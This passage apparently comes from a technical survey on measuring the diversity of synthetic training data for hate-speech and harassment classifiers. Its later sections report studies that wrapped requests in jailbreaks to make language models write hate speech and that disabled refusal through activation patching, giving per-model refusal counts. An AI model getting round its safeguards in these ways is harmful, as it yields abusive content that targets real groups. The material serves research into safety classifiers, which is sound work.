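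Lexical measures do not capture meaning. A set of 450 threats will score well on distinct-n even if the threats differ only in their choice of synonyms, or only in the victim's name, job and home town. Two posts can also share nearly all their words when only one of them violates the policy, as in the pair about burning or repainting a mosque. Deleting one of that pair to improve the score would remove a contrast that the classifier needs.

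### Distances between embeddings

To get closer to meaning, most recent measures use an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers (its embedding) so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Mean pairwise distance averages the distance between embeddings over all pairs of texts:

mean pairwise distance = 2/(n(n − 1)) × Σᵢ﹤ⱼ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)),

where cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, equal to 1 when they point the same way. It is the most widely used embedding-based measure, according to Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, but it rewards extremes. Imagine texts placed along a line from 0 to 1. If half are at 0 and half at 1, the mean distance is 0.5. If they are spread evenly over the whole line, it is only 0.33. Two sentences copied a thousand times each can thus outscore a set with something everywhere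 in between.

Some pipelines use distances as a filter during generation. *GRAID* (Rad, Purpura and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rewrite harmful prompts and sends a rewrite back if its embedding is too similar to that of the original. This rules out near-copies of the source, but the rewrites can still resemble each other.

The Vendi score, introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022), comes from ecology, where researchers often define diversity as the exponential of the entropy of the species in a habitat. The developer first fills an n × n matrix *K* with the similarity of every pair of texts, with 1 for a text and itself. If λ₁, …, λₙ are the eigenvalues of *K*/n, then

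Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

The result is an effective number of different texts, ranging from 1 if all n texts are identical to n if no two have anything in common.

For the forum's four kinds of harassment, set the similarity to 1 for two posts of the same kind and to 0 for posts of different kinds. The non-zero eigenvalues are then simply the shares of the four kinds, so the collected posts score

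exp(−(0.70 ln 0.70 + 0.20 ln 0.20 + 0.08 ln 0.08 + 0.02 ln 0.02)) = 2.34.

The table compares the three versions of the training set, using only their harmful posts.

| Measure | Collected posts | With 1,800 posts of the generator's choice | With 450 posts per kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds present | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| Vendi score | 2.34 | 1.53 | 3.98 |
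| Vendi score of order 2 | 1.86 | 1.27 | 3.95 |

The count of kinds does not change, while the Vendi score drops by a third when allocation is left to the generator and approaches its maximum of 4 under equal allocation. Both measures belong to the same family. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to the Hill numbers, which ecologists define as (Σ λᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)) for an order q. At order 0 the formula counts the kinds present, however rare. The ordinary Vendi score is the limit at order 1, and higher orders give rare kinds less and less weight.

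Even at order 1, the Vendi score is a poor way to detect a missing kind of harassment. If the developer deleted all four posts of feigned concern from the set in the middle column, the score would fall only from 1.53 to 1.51. That difference would be too small to distinguish from noise in any real measurement, even though the classifier would have lost its only examples of that kind of harassment.

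A diversity measure combines several properties into one number. Su and colleagues use the three that Andrew Stirling proposed in 2007: variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the items fill them) and disparity (how different the categories are from one another). The three forum sets have equal variety and differ only in balance. To test 21 measures, Su and colleagues built sequences of five datasets of 10,000 items, changing one property and holding the other two fixed, and checked whether each measure moved in the right direction. They used both simulated points and Wikipedia texts sorted by topic. Several measures beat mean pairwise distance on all three properties. The best overall was graph entropy, which first links the embeddings into a network. Disparity was the hardest property to detect, and detection was harder in real text than in simulated data.

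The tests cover encyclopedia topics, where the categories are reasonably clear. It is unclear whether the ranking would hold for feigned and sincere concern, which share a topic and most of their vocabulary.

A developer also has to choose which texts to include in the calculation. In a classification dataset, only the diversity of the inputs matters, not that of the labels, as *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets* (2025) points out for sentiment data. For a safety classifier, it makes sense to score the harmful and harmless texts separately as well, because varied harmless texts can raise a combined score even when the harmful ones are much alike. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) reports a similar pattern in image generators. It computed the Vendi score both over whole sets of generated images and within each class, and found that some models produced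 distinct classes but too little variety within each class.

### When variety is unrealistic

All these scores are computed from the dataset alone, so unrealistic posts can raise them. Suppose 200 of the generator's insults are in ten styles that nobody on the forum uses, such as mock-Shakespearean abuse, a villain's monologue or a hostile press release, with 20 posts in each. If each style counts as a separate region, the Vendi score of the set in the table's middle column rises from 1.53 to 2.63, higher than that of the real posts, even though threats, coded slurs and feigned concern are as scarce as before.

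Rad and colleagues report a distinct-2 score of 0.083 for harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset before augmentation and 0.308 after it. The average sentence also grew from 14 to 26 words, and the reading level rose from about third grade to ninth. The augmented prompts are more varied, but they also look less like what the original users typed, and distinct-2 cannot separate the two effects.

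### Comparison with real texts

The obvious remedy is to measure generated texts against real ones. The standard method comes from research on image generators. Around each real text, draw a ball that just reaches its k-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated texts that fall inside at least one of these balls, so it measures realism. For recall, swap the roles: draw the balls around generated texts and count the share of real texts inside them. (This recall describes a dataset and has nothing to do with the share of harmful texts that a classifier flags.)

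Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, set out to repair a flaw in precision and recall. Each text's ball extends to its kth nearest neighbour, so a text far from all others gets a huge ball. Suppose four real texts lie at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, two unrealistic generated texts lie at −10 and 10, and k = 1. The generated texts are 20 apart, so each has a ball of radius 20 that contains all four real texts. Recall is therefore 100%, even though neither generated text resembles a real one. Naeem and colleagues observe that generators often produce many unrealistic but varied samples, so this problem can arise in practice.

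Their replacements draw balls only around the real texts. With N real texts xᵢ, M generated texts yⱼ and B(xᵢ) for the ball around xᵢ,

density = (1/(kM)) × (number of pairs with yⱼ inside B(xᵢ)),

coverage = (1/N) × (number of real texts xᵢ with at least one yⱼ inside B(xᵢ)).

Density, which replaces precision, counts how many of the balls around real texts contain each generated text, so a cluster of output around one odd real text adds little to the score. Nearest-neighbour coverage replaces recall and is correctly 0% in the example.

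Coverage has a known ceiling, which helps in reading it. If real and generated texts come from the same distribution, its expected value is

1 − [(N − 1)…(N − k)] / [(M + N − 1)…(M + N − k)].

For large samples of equal size, the expected coverage of a perfect generator approaches 1 − 1/2ᵏ, which is only 50% at k = 1. Naeem and colleagues recommend k = 5 with 10,000 real and 10,000 generated samples, for an expected 96.9%. Generating more samples also raises the score, even if the generator is no better. With 200 real posts and 1,800 generated ones, a perfect generator would reach 90% at k = 1. Two generators' scores are therefore comparable only at the same number of outputs.

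For rare harms the measure has two further weaknesses. First, feigned concern makes up 2% of the forum's posts, so a generator that never writes it can still have 98% coverage. Second, those posts may be counted as covered anyway. At k = 5, the ball around a post of feigned concern has to reach five neighbours, but the forum has only three other posts of that kind. The ball therefore extends into some other kind of harassment, and a generated insult can fall inside it. Computing coverage separately for each kind is unlikely to be reliable with only four real posts of feigned concern. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* reports that about 100 generated images per class were too few for robust estimates.

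Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, propose a measure that also takes proportions into account. It starts from the optimal transport distance W, the smallest average distance over which one must move the generated texts to turn their distribution into that of the reference texts. Part of this distance arises because generated texts are not close to any reference text. Call that part W₀, the average distance from a generated text to its nearest reference text. The rest arises because the generated texts crowd around some reference texts and neglect others. With κ for the average distance between two reference texts,

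fidelity = exp(−W₀/κ), diversity = exp(−(W − W₀)/κ).

The reference here is the forum's real posts, and the distance between any two different kinds of post is 1. Every post in both augmented sets belongs to a real kind, so both have a fidelity of 1. For diversity, W is the share of posts that would have to change kind to match the reference, which is 18% when the generator chooses the kinds and 40.5% under equal allocation. With κ = 0.463, this gives diversity scores of 0.68 and 0.42 respectively. The Vendi score ranked equal allocation higher.

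Both calculations are correct. Wang and colleagues' measure gives higher scores to data that resembles the reference, and real traffic consists mostly of insults. If the reference instead had equal numbers of all four kinds, the scores would be 0.43 and 0.94, with equal allocation scoring higher. A developer who wants good recall on rare kinds of harm has to give them more weight in the reference, because a random sample of traffic will contain mostly the common kinds.

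### Fill distance and the choice of personas

Averages forgive one large hole. Fill distance does the reverse and reports only the largest:

fill distance = max over x in the target of (min over s in the selected set of d(x, s)).

Fill distance is the largest distance from any target item to its nearest selected item. In the four-kind example, it is 0 for all three training sets and would rise to 1 if the last post of feigned concern were removed. It therefore detects a loss that barely changed the Vendi score, but it doesn't distinguish between one example of a kind and 450.

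Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaHate*, used farthest-point sampling to choose characters for a language model to play while writing training data for hate-speech detectors. They wanted 2,285 personas from a pool of 457,000 short descriptions, some inferred from hateful posts on the forum 4chan and some from a general collection called PersonaHub. Random selection mostly picks from the crowded parts of the pool, such as generic political commentators. Farthest-point sampling instead starts with one random persona and repeatedly adds the remaining persona farthest from all those already chosen.

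| Selection method | Fill distance (lower is better) | Mean distance to nearest selected neighbour | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.781 | 0.312 | not given |
| Density-aware farthest-point | 0.686 | 0.415 | 1,370 seconds |
| Farthest-point | 0.686 | 0.415 | 30 seconds |

Farthest-point sampling left a smaller worst gap than random selection and chose less redundant personas. The density-aware variant gave the same figures but took 45 times as long.

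The improvement is real, but it is partly expected because farthest-point sampling works by shrinking the gap that fill distance measures. A fill distance of 0.686 also means that some persona in the pool has a cosine similarity of only 0.31 to its nearest selected persona. That persona may be an important rare voice or a garbled description, and the score would be the same either way. Most importantly, the comparison measures coverage of the persona pool, which helps a classifier only if varied personas lead to varied hate speech.

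Zhang and colleagues tested whether varied personas lead to varied text. With GPT-4o-mini as the generator, adding personas to the prompt raised the mean pairwise distance between outputs from 0.42 to 0.58 and lowered the fill distance to a held-out reference corpus from 0.81 to 0.67. Across pairs of personas, the distance between two personas and the distance between their outputs had a rank correlation of 0.61, so personas that differed more tended to produce text that differed more, but not consistently.

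Outputs written with PersonaHub personas were more diverse than those written with 4chan personas, with a higher mean pairwise distance (0.62 against 0.51) and more distinct words per thousand samples (3,412 against 2,847). But judges labelled only 6.8% of them hateful, against 21.3% for the 4chan personas. If the diversity figures cover all outputs, as they appear to, much of PersonaHub's higher diversity comes from harmless monologues. Determining which source covers hate speech better would require measuring diversity separately for hateful and harmless outputs.

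They also measured how much each of their eight generators contributed. They placed anchor points throughout the combined output and assigned each point to the generator with the nearest text. Llama-3.1-8B produced 19% of the texts and was nearest to 22.4% of the points. Claude 3 Haiku refused most requests and produced only 2.4% of the texts, but was nearest to 5.8% of the points, so its few outputs were unusually distinctive. Because the anchor points came from the generators' output, a kind of hate speech that none of the eight writes has no anchor point, and omitting it doesn't lower any generator's score.

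### Dependence on the embedding model

Every distance in the last three subsections depends on the embedding model. For a dataset with four kinds of harassment in equal numbers, the Vendi score is 4 if the embedding model gives posts of different kinds a similarity of 0. If it gives them 0.8, perhaps because they are all short, angry English posts from one forum, the same data scores 1.80. A Vendi score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with scores from the same model and similarity function, and published values from different papers can't be ranked.

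The choice of embedding model also determines which texts count as different. Su and colleagues note that embeddings can represent style or meaning, and that a diversity score reflects whichever the embedding captures. A model trained to group texts by topic may place "I do worry that someone as fragile as you won't see the spring" close to sincere messages of support. The score would then barely reflect the difference between them, which is the most important distinction in the policy.

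Naeem and colleagues found that the usual image embeddings, which came from a network trained on everyday photographs, gave unexpected results on handwritten digits and spectrograms. An untrained network with random weights gave more sensible comparisons on those images. Harmful text may pose a similar problem if an embedding model was trained on little coded abuse, since it might not place a new slur near an old one.

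Wang and colleagues tried several standard clustering methods on embeddings of synthetic maths problems and found no well-separated clusters, although the problems were designed to differ in structure. Their transport measure still detected the differences when they applied it to individual texts. A developer who counts clusters to estimate coverage may get a number that reflects the clustering algorithm more than the data.

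### Counting over a list of harms and attributes

A list avoids embeddings altogether. The developer writes down the kinds of harm and the attributes that should vary, such as target group, language or form of request, and computes

list coverage = (entries with at least m examples) / (all entries).

Coverage depends heavily on the minimum m. With m = 1, all three forum sets cover all four kinds. With m = 50, the collected posts cover one, the generator's choice covers two, and equal allocation covers all four.

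A list of target groups also makes balance easy to measure. Zhang and colleagues counted the groups in HateXplain, a dataset of human-written posts, and found that the three most frequent account for 44.4% of labelled instances and the ten least frequent for 2.7%. The largest group in HateXplain is 894 times the size of the smallest. In their own synthetic training set, which covers 34 groups, the largest is about 1.17 times the size of the smallest.

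Coverage figures depend on the stage of the pipeline at which examples are counted. Zhang and colleagues sent each generator 155,380 prompts, one for every combination of persona, target group and positive or negative sentiment, so a count of prompts would show complete coverage of every group. After refusals and labelling, however, 13.9% of the valid outputs counted as hate speech. The balanced set was meant to have 1,000 hateful examples per group, or 34,000 in total, but some groups fell short and it ended up with 33,726.

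Counting each attribute separately can hide gaps in their combinations. Suppose a forum tracks four kinds of harassment and five target groups. A dataset can include every kind and every group while filling only five of the 20 combinations. If every threat in it is aimed at women and every coded slur at Muslims, a classifier could learn to associate threats only with women. Filling every combination quickly becomes harder as the lists grow. HaloGuard's 2,940 subcategories in ten languages would already make 29,400 combinations.

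Measuring coverage against a more detailed list of harms reveals more gaps, but experts are more likely to dispute the list's entries. In *NodeSyn*, Rashid, Yang and colleagues (2026) built three-level lists of harms to generate test questions for language models. Reviewers agreed on at least 90% of the two upper levels, but experts disagreed so much about the third that the team trained a model to write it. Questions generated from the third level led language models to give unsafe answers significantly more often than questions based on only two levels.

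### Estimating what a generator has yet to write

A list shows gaps only among the entries somebody thought of. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, makes an inference about kinds that have not appeared at all. Sort a random sample of N texts into kinds, and let f₁ be the number of kinds that occur exactly once. Then

estimated share of unseen kinds = f₁ / N.

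If 25 of 500 generated prompts are each the only one of their kind, about 25/500 = 5% of the generator's output consists of kinds that have not yet appeared. Each of those 25 would have been of a new kind to a developer who had seen only the other 499 prompts, so the next prompt should also have about a 5% chance of being of a new kind. With numbers this small, chance can move the estimate by a percentage point or two either way.

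The 5% is a share of output, and it may consist of fifty unseen kinds or five thousand. The estimate also depends on how finely the developer sorts the prompts. If every difference in wording counts as a new kind, nearly all 500 prompts are unique and the estimate is close to 100%. If the only kinds are "threat" and "insult", it is zero. It is useful to track the estimate as generation goes on. Once it is close to zero, giving the same generator more prompts with the same instructions will mostly produce kinds already in the set.

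However, the estimate covers only the generator's own distribution. With no kind specified, the forum's generator produced 1,620 insults, 162 threats and 18 coded slurs. No kind occurs only once, so Good–Turing gives an unseen share of zero. That is correct for the generator, which produces no other kinds, but the estimate misses feigned concern because the generator never writes it.

To learn about the deployment distribution, the developer has to apply the formula to a random sample of real harmful posts. If ten posts in such a sample of 200 were each the only one of their kind, about 5% of the forum's harassment would be of kinds missing from the sample. Posts flagged by an existing classifier are not a random sample, because the kinds that the classifier misses would almost never appear among them.

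### Functional tests

Another approach is to test the classifier on one kind of case at a time instead of examining the training data. The best-known example for hate speech is HateCheck, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2021. It sorts short test posts into 29 functions. Eighteen are forms of hate, such as slurs, threats and hateful posts with altered spelling. The other eleven are harmless contrasts, such as a reclaimed slur or a post that quotes hate speech to condemn it. HateCheck measures accuracy separately for each function, so a high average can't hide a failure on one kind of case.

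A functional test for the forum might have 50 posts of each kind of harassment, and 50 posts of sincere concern to contrast with the feigned ones. The classifier in the earlier example, with 93.1% recall overall, would catch none of the 50 posts of feigned concern. That result would mean, with 95% confidence, that its recall on such posts is below about 6%.

Low accuracy on a function is strong evidence of a weakness, but high accuracy is weaker evidence of strength because the test posts are short, clear and often made from templates. A classifier may pass them and still fail on the longer, messier posts of real users. The tests also leave out any kind of post that is missing from the list of functions. Röttger and colleagues based their list on earlier research and interviews with people at organisations that deal with online hate, rather than taking it from a generator.

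The test set needs to be independent of the generator. In the forum example, a test set from the same generator also lacked feigned concern, so it could not reveal the gap, and a larger one would have the same problem. Kinds of output that the generator rarely produces are likely to be missing too. If one output in 10,000 is of some kind, a test set of 500 has a 95% chance of containing none of it.

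Reference-based scores are open to the same mistake. For their maths experiment, Wang and colleagues used a reference set from the same pipeline as the data being scored, so that differences in linguistic style would not obscure differences in the problems' structure. This was reasonable for their question, but a developer who did the same with harassment would measure how well one batch of generated posts covers another, and could get a perfect score even if both batches lacked a whole kind of harassment. Using a different generator for the test set helps only where the two generators have different gaps.

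### Whether the scores predict classifier performance

A diversity score is most useful if developers can use it to choose a dataset before training. The highest published correlation between a diversity score and test accuracy, 0.973, comes from a maths experiment by Wang and colleagues. They made seven synthetic datasets of about the same size by rewriting problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. Each dataset started from between 0.1% and 10% of the original problems, with more variants of each when there were fewer originals. They trained a small language model (Llama-3.2-1B) on each dataset and tested it on real GSM8K problems. Fidelity had a correlation of −0.670 with test accuracy, which was not statistically significant.

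That correlation is impressive for a score that requires no training, but the experiment was an easy test. The seven datasets differ only in their number of original problems, so any score that rises with that number will correlate with any other measure that does. Real candidate datasets usually differ in label quality, realism and length at once. The model was also trained to solve maths problems, a task with no rare class to miss.

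Deshpande and colleagues provide the closest test for safety classifiers. They took training sets for detecting four faults in language models' answers (unfaithfulness to a source, toxicity, hallucination and sycophancy) and replaced all the faulty examples with ones generated by steering activations. They trained 112 detectors based on Mistral-7B, 28 per fault, using every combination of four steering methods and seven strengths, and tested them on answers from the original datasets. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random faulty answer higher than a random sound one.

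They then checked which scores, computed before training, correlated with a high AUROC. The usual practice combines two scores, one for whether the text shows the intended fault and one for whether it is coherent. They added a diversity score and combined all three with a harmonic mean, so that a low value on any one lowers the combined score. The table gives the correlations for two of the faults.

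| Scores combined | Sycophancy | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Fault and coherence | 0.38 | −0.05 |
| With variety of vocabulary within each text | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| With inverse compression ratio | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| With n-gram diversity | 0.43 | 0.27 |

With 28 runs, a correlation has to exceed about 0.37 to be statistically significant. Adding diversity made little difference for sycophancy, and for unfaithfulness it made a useless score weakly predictive. In the main experiment, no combination that included diversity had a correlation above 0.49, while coherence alone reached 0.60 for unfaithfulness. In a smaller experiment on unfaithfulness, which steered one layer of the model at a time, the combined scores reached correlations of 0.62 to 0.65 over 24 runs. Diversity enters these figures only as part of a combination, so they don't establish how well it predicts performance by itself.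 Deshpande and colleagues put more weight on the correlations being consistently positive than on any single coefficient.

Studies of image classifiers have had similar results, and suggest that scores linked to real data track classifier performance better. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) compared diversity measures with the performance of classifiers trained on chest X-rays. Measures based only on the images or their metadata had limited correlations with AUROC. Semantic measures correlated more strongly, as did the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets of embeddings.

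The embedding model matters here as well. *Discriminative Span as a Predictor of Synthetic Data Utility via Classifier Reconstruction* (2026) trained three networks on real negative images and synthetic positive ones. The Fréchet distance had a correlation of 0.52 with the best network's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) when the embeddings came from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, but only 0.11 with another embedding model. The accuracy of a simple linear classifier on the CLIP embeddings was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.99. Such a classifier would be easy enough for most safety teams to train.

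Su and colleagues caution that a measure's correlation with performance does not show that it captures diversity, because it may be tracking text quality or something else that helps training. Diversity can also increase without helping training. A clinical expert in the X-ray study named the scanner as the main source of diversity in practice, but when the researchers added images from a second scanner to the training set, the classifier learned a shortcut. If a developer uses certain personas or generators only for harmful examples, a safety classifier could learn a similar shortcut, even though nearly every diversity score would rise.

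## How generated harmful text differs from human-written text

The forum example, in which the generator wrote no feigned concern, is invented. Several studies have compared the output of real generators with human-written text, and most found a difference without isolating its cause. There are several possible causes. Safety training can make a generator refuse a request or soften what it writes, and generators tend to repeat typical outputs even without it. The prompt also affects the wording of the examples and the proportion of each kind, and filters discard examples that look odd. A developer needs to know which cause is responsible in order to choose a fix, because switching to a generator that doesn't refuse won't correct a bad filter.

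### Vocabulary and explicitness

*‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›* (Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko, 2025) makes the most direct comparison of abusive vocabulary. Five models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Cogito families rewrote two collections of sentences as toxic text. One was the neutral half of ParaDetox, a dataset that pairs toxic sentences written by people with neutral paraphrases, and the other was negative reviews from SST-2. The human toxic sentences contained 390 different insults, and the ten generated sets each contained between 293 and 386.

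The most varied generated set therefore has only four fewer distinct insults than the human one. Repetition differs more, at least for one generator. The most common term in the human data occurs 6,080 times, which is 42% of all uses of the five most common terms. In the Qwen3-32B data, the most common term occurs 15,413 times, or 56%. For Llama 3 8B, the share is 41%, about the same as in the human data. Pletenev and colleagues conclude that language models in general use a small and repetitive stock of insults, but these counts support that more clearly for Qwen than for Llama.

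The generated text also seems more explicit. The five most common terms occur 27,758 times in the Qwen3-32B set and 14,458 times in the human data, though the sets may differ in size. The prompt told the models to add profanity if possible, so that instruction, rather than the models' usual output, may explain the difference. Spelling and punctuation differ too. In the printed examples, one human sentence is all lower case with no punctuation, while its generated counterpart has a capital letter, a comma and an exclamation mark.

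Pletenev and colleagues trained models on this data to rewrite toxic text politely, and they attribute the models' poor results to the data's narrow vocabulary. However, their experiment did not vary vocabulary independently of other factors. Across the ten generated sets, the number of different insults in the training data has a correlation of only 0.12 with the number left in the trained model's output, and their explanation predicts a negative correlation.

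Research on ordinary text suggests that small samples can be misleading when comparing the variety of words in generated and human text. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) compared human tweets with replies by language models playing social-media users, using a logarithmic variant of distinct-1. The models scored higher than people in small samples and lower in large ones, probably because each generated reply is varied but later replies reuse the same words, while each new human author adds some vocabulary of their own.

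Generated text can also differ from human writing without having a poorer vocabulary. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) compared four ChatGPT models with 240 human writers on six aspects of vocabulary and found differences on all six. The newer models were further from the human writers than the older ones, even though ChatGPT-4.5 had a more diverse vocabulary than its predecessors. None of this text was abusive, so the result may not hold for insults.

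### Length, target groups, slang and language

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, used nine language models to repeat an earlier study of generated hate speech. They wrote three negative and three positive or neutral prompts about each of 34 identity groups. They gave each prompt to each model three times in plain form and three times inside each of two jailbreaks, which produced 16,524 outputs. Another model, GPT-5-mini, then labelled every output as hateful, not hateful or declined.

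Length depended heavily on the generator. Given identical prompts and the same maximum length, Dolly2, OPT and Mistral-Instruct produced outputs with median lengths of 184, 45 and 68 words, respectively. These three models almost never refused, so refusals have little effect on the comparison.

The share of hateful outputs ranged from about 38% to 53% across the identity groups, and was highest for religious groups and lowest for disability and sexuality. Hateful content was spread much more evenly across groups than in the human-written posts in HateXplain, because the prompts asked about every group equally often. The remaining differences might come from the generators or from the labelling model, which was less accurate for some groups than for others. On the earlier study's human-labelled texts, the labelling model's F1 score was 0.959 for texts about Christians and 0.754 for texts about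 Asian people.

Slang and dialect are harder to count than swear words, and there is much less evidence about them. A generator can use a coded term that appeared after its training data was collected only if the prompt includes it. In *Exploring responsible applications of Synthetic Data to advance Online Safety Research*, Johansson, Bright and colleagues (2024) write more generally that augmentation can multiply scarce types of example but cannot capture changes that come after the original data. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang and colleagues list the norms of particular platforms among the things that are hard to reproduce in synthetic text, so they test their detectors on human-written benchmarks.

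Most of these comparisons use English, and a pipeline that works in one language may not work equally well in another. *Hate Speech Detection in Limited Data Contexts using Synthetic Data Generation* (2023) generated examples for languages with little labelled data and got better quality in Vietnamese than in Hindi, though that result reflects the methods and models of its time.

### Refusal and softening

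Becker and colleagues' counts show how far refusal can go. Each model received 1,836 requests.

| Generator | Hateful | Not hateful | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 455 | 338 | 1,043 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 699 | 1,137 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0 | 315 | 1,521 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | 316 | 1,520 |
| Vicuna | 874 | 761 | 201 |
| Baichuan2 | 873 | 852 | 111 |
| Dolly2 | 857 | 971 | 8 |
| OPT | 742 | 1,070 | 24 |
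| Mistral-Instruct | 1,253 | 577 | 6 |

The zeros for the two newest OpenAI models are probably reliable, because human reviewers agreed with the labelling model on all 100 outputs they checked from each. In the original study, GPT-3.5 produced 1,079 hateful texts and GPT-4 produced 312. The two studies labelled their texts differently, but the main reason for the drop is that jailbreaks that used to work on these models had stopped working. A developer who re-runs an old pipeline can therefore get a different dataset from the same code.

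Refusals can remove harmless examples too. GPT-5-nano gave 315 non-hateful answers, close to the 306 positive or neutral requests it received without a jailbreak. If those are the requests it answered, it refused nearly everything inside a jailbreak, including harmless requests. A developer who uses the same jailbreak template for both labels could therefore lose the hard negatives along with the harmful texts.

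Softening is harder to notice than refusal because the generator still returns a text. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave language models harmful passages to translate, summarise or extend. Some models declined to translate a passage and instead offered a politer version that was still harmful. A pipeline that accepted such versions would have harmful examples in every category but lack the most extreme wording.

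Refusal cannot fully explain the repetition that Pletenev and colleagues found. They disabled refusal with activation patching, which interferes with the part of a model's internal activations that produces refusals, and Qwen3-32B still relied heavily on one word. This doesn't establish what the other causes are, but a model that has stopped refusing may still prefer some kinds of wording.

### Typical outputs, and whether several generators help

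A language model that answers the same request many times tends to give variations on a few common answers. *BARRED* cites this clustering as a reason for its prompting method, in which the generator lists many possible values for an attribute before writing any examples.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar language models' answers are on 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, such as writing a slogan or a metaphor. They sampled 50 answers per request from each of 25 models and computed the mean cosine similarity of the answers' embeddings. Within a single model, the mean exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto word for word. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models may share training data or have been trained on one another's output, but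 companies do not publish enough about their training to check this. They warn that combining several models may not give real diversity.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that a similarity of 0.8 is meaningless without a suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues had compared their figures with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which typically score between 0.1 and 0.2. But two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Nobody had collected human answers to the same requests, so it is unknown whether fifty people would have varied more than fifty samples from a model.

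The dispute matters for safety data because similar embeddings could conceal a missing kind of harm or exaggerate a harmless resemblance. Counting ideas directly avoids this problem. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from three companies for metaphors about time, and a language model labelled what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of these answers, and in 90.2% of answers from 43 other models, which Jiang and colleagues had shared. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested, so these figures are higher than most of the topics would give, but they show that many models can share one strongly dominant answer.

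Using several generators removes a gap only if they don't all share it. Suppose each of three generators has a 30% chance of never writing some kind of harassment. All three would omit it 2.7% of the time if their gaps were independent, but 30% of the time if their gaps were identical, in which case the second and third generators would add nothing. The requests in *Artificial Hivemind* were English and non-toxic, so its similarity figures can't show where harmful text falls between these extremes.

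Becker and colleagues' table shows the effect of refusal more clearly. Pooling the outputs of GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS would give 5,508 texts, none of them hateful. Including Mistral-Instruct would add 1,253 hateful texts, all in Mistral's style, while the harmless texts would come from all four models. A classifier could then learn to treat Mistral's style as a sign of hateful text, unless the harmless texts also came mainly from Mistral.

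An extra generator can still help, as in *PersonaHate*, where Claude 3 Haiku contributed few but distinctive texts. Changing the prompt may require fewer resources than adding a model, though. The models tested by Schaeffer and colleagues compared time to 37 things, 26 of which appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors at once. The researchers also tested prompting as a remedy and found that it reliably raised the measured diversity. Changing the sampling method seems less effective. Jiang and colleagues combined a high temperature with min-p sampling, which adjusts the cut-off for unlikely words to the model's confidence, but 61.2% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Pletenev and colleagues also used min-p and got the repetitive insults described earlier.

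### Effects of the prompt

A prompt template can add its own features to every example. Becker and colleagues noticed that outputs written under jailbreak prompts contained profanity even when they were not hateful. The jailbreaks also seem to have made some harmless requests produce hate. Mistral-Instruct received 918 negative requests but produced 1,253 texts that the labelling model classified as hateful, so at least 335 of these came from positive or neutral requests. Some are probably labelling errors, because the labelling model was more likely to flag a harmless text than to miss a hateful one. Even so, a developer who labelled each text by its request would have put a lot of hateful text in the harmless class.

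Becker and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of refusal by sending the same requests to the same models with and without jailbreaks. The share of hateful outputs was 13% for plain prompts and 39% for jailbroken ones. However, a jailbreak changes the style and content of an answer as well as the model's willingness to give one, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of refusal alone.

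*Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* compared ways of setting up the same models and found that including a few examples in the prompt brought their vocabulary closer to that of human tweets. The comparison covers only vocabulary in political tweets, so it does not show whether examples also bring in new kinds of abuse.

### Effects of filtering

Filters change a dataset even when every text they keep is correct. To build their own test material, Chu and colleagues had an uncensored model write 100 questions for each of ten categories of harm. Annotators cut these to 50 per category, removing near-duplicates, unrealistic questions and ones they found hard to understand. The model wrote five answers to each remaining question, and the researchers kept only those that OpenAI's moderation model classified as harmful, which left 1,357 of 2,500 answers.

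The generator wrote 250 answers each for self-harm instructions and threatening harassment, but after filtering, the first category had 225 and the second had 46. Some answers may have been counted under a neighbouring category, but the filtered set is no longer balanced. Two annotators then checked 400 of the remaining answers and agreed that all were harmful. Their check did not cover the discarded answers, which may include harmful ones that the moderation model missed.

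Casula and Tonelli (2024), in *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection*, used an even narrower filter. They added about 30,000 synthetic posts to 1,000 human-written ones, using the small models OPT and T5 and instruction-tuned versions of both. They then discarded every synthetic post whose label did not match the prediction of a classifier trained on the same 1,000 human-written posts. This filter would be most likely to remove generated hate speech of a kind missing from those 1,000 posts.

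Agreement on a label also does not make a text realistic. Casula and Tonelli inspected 1,120 generated texts by hand and judged none of those from their best-performing T5 set-up realistic. The generators had at most 1.3 billion parameters and are far weaker than current models, so the finding is mainly evidence that unrealistic texts can still be useful for training.

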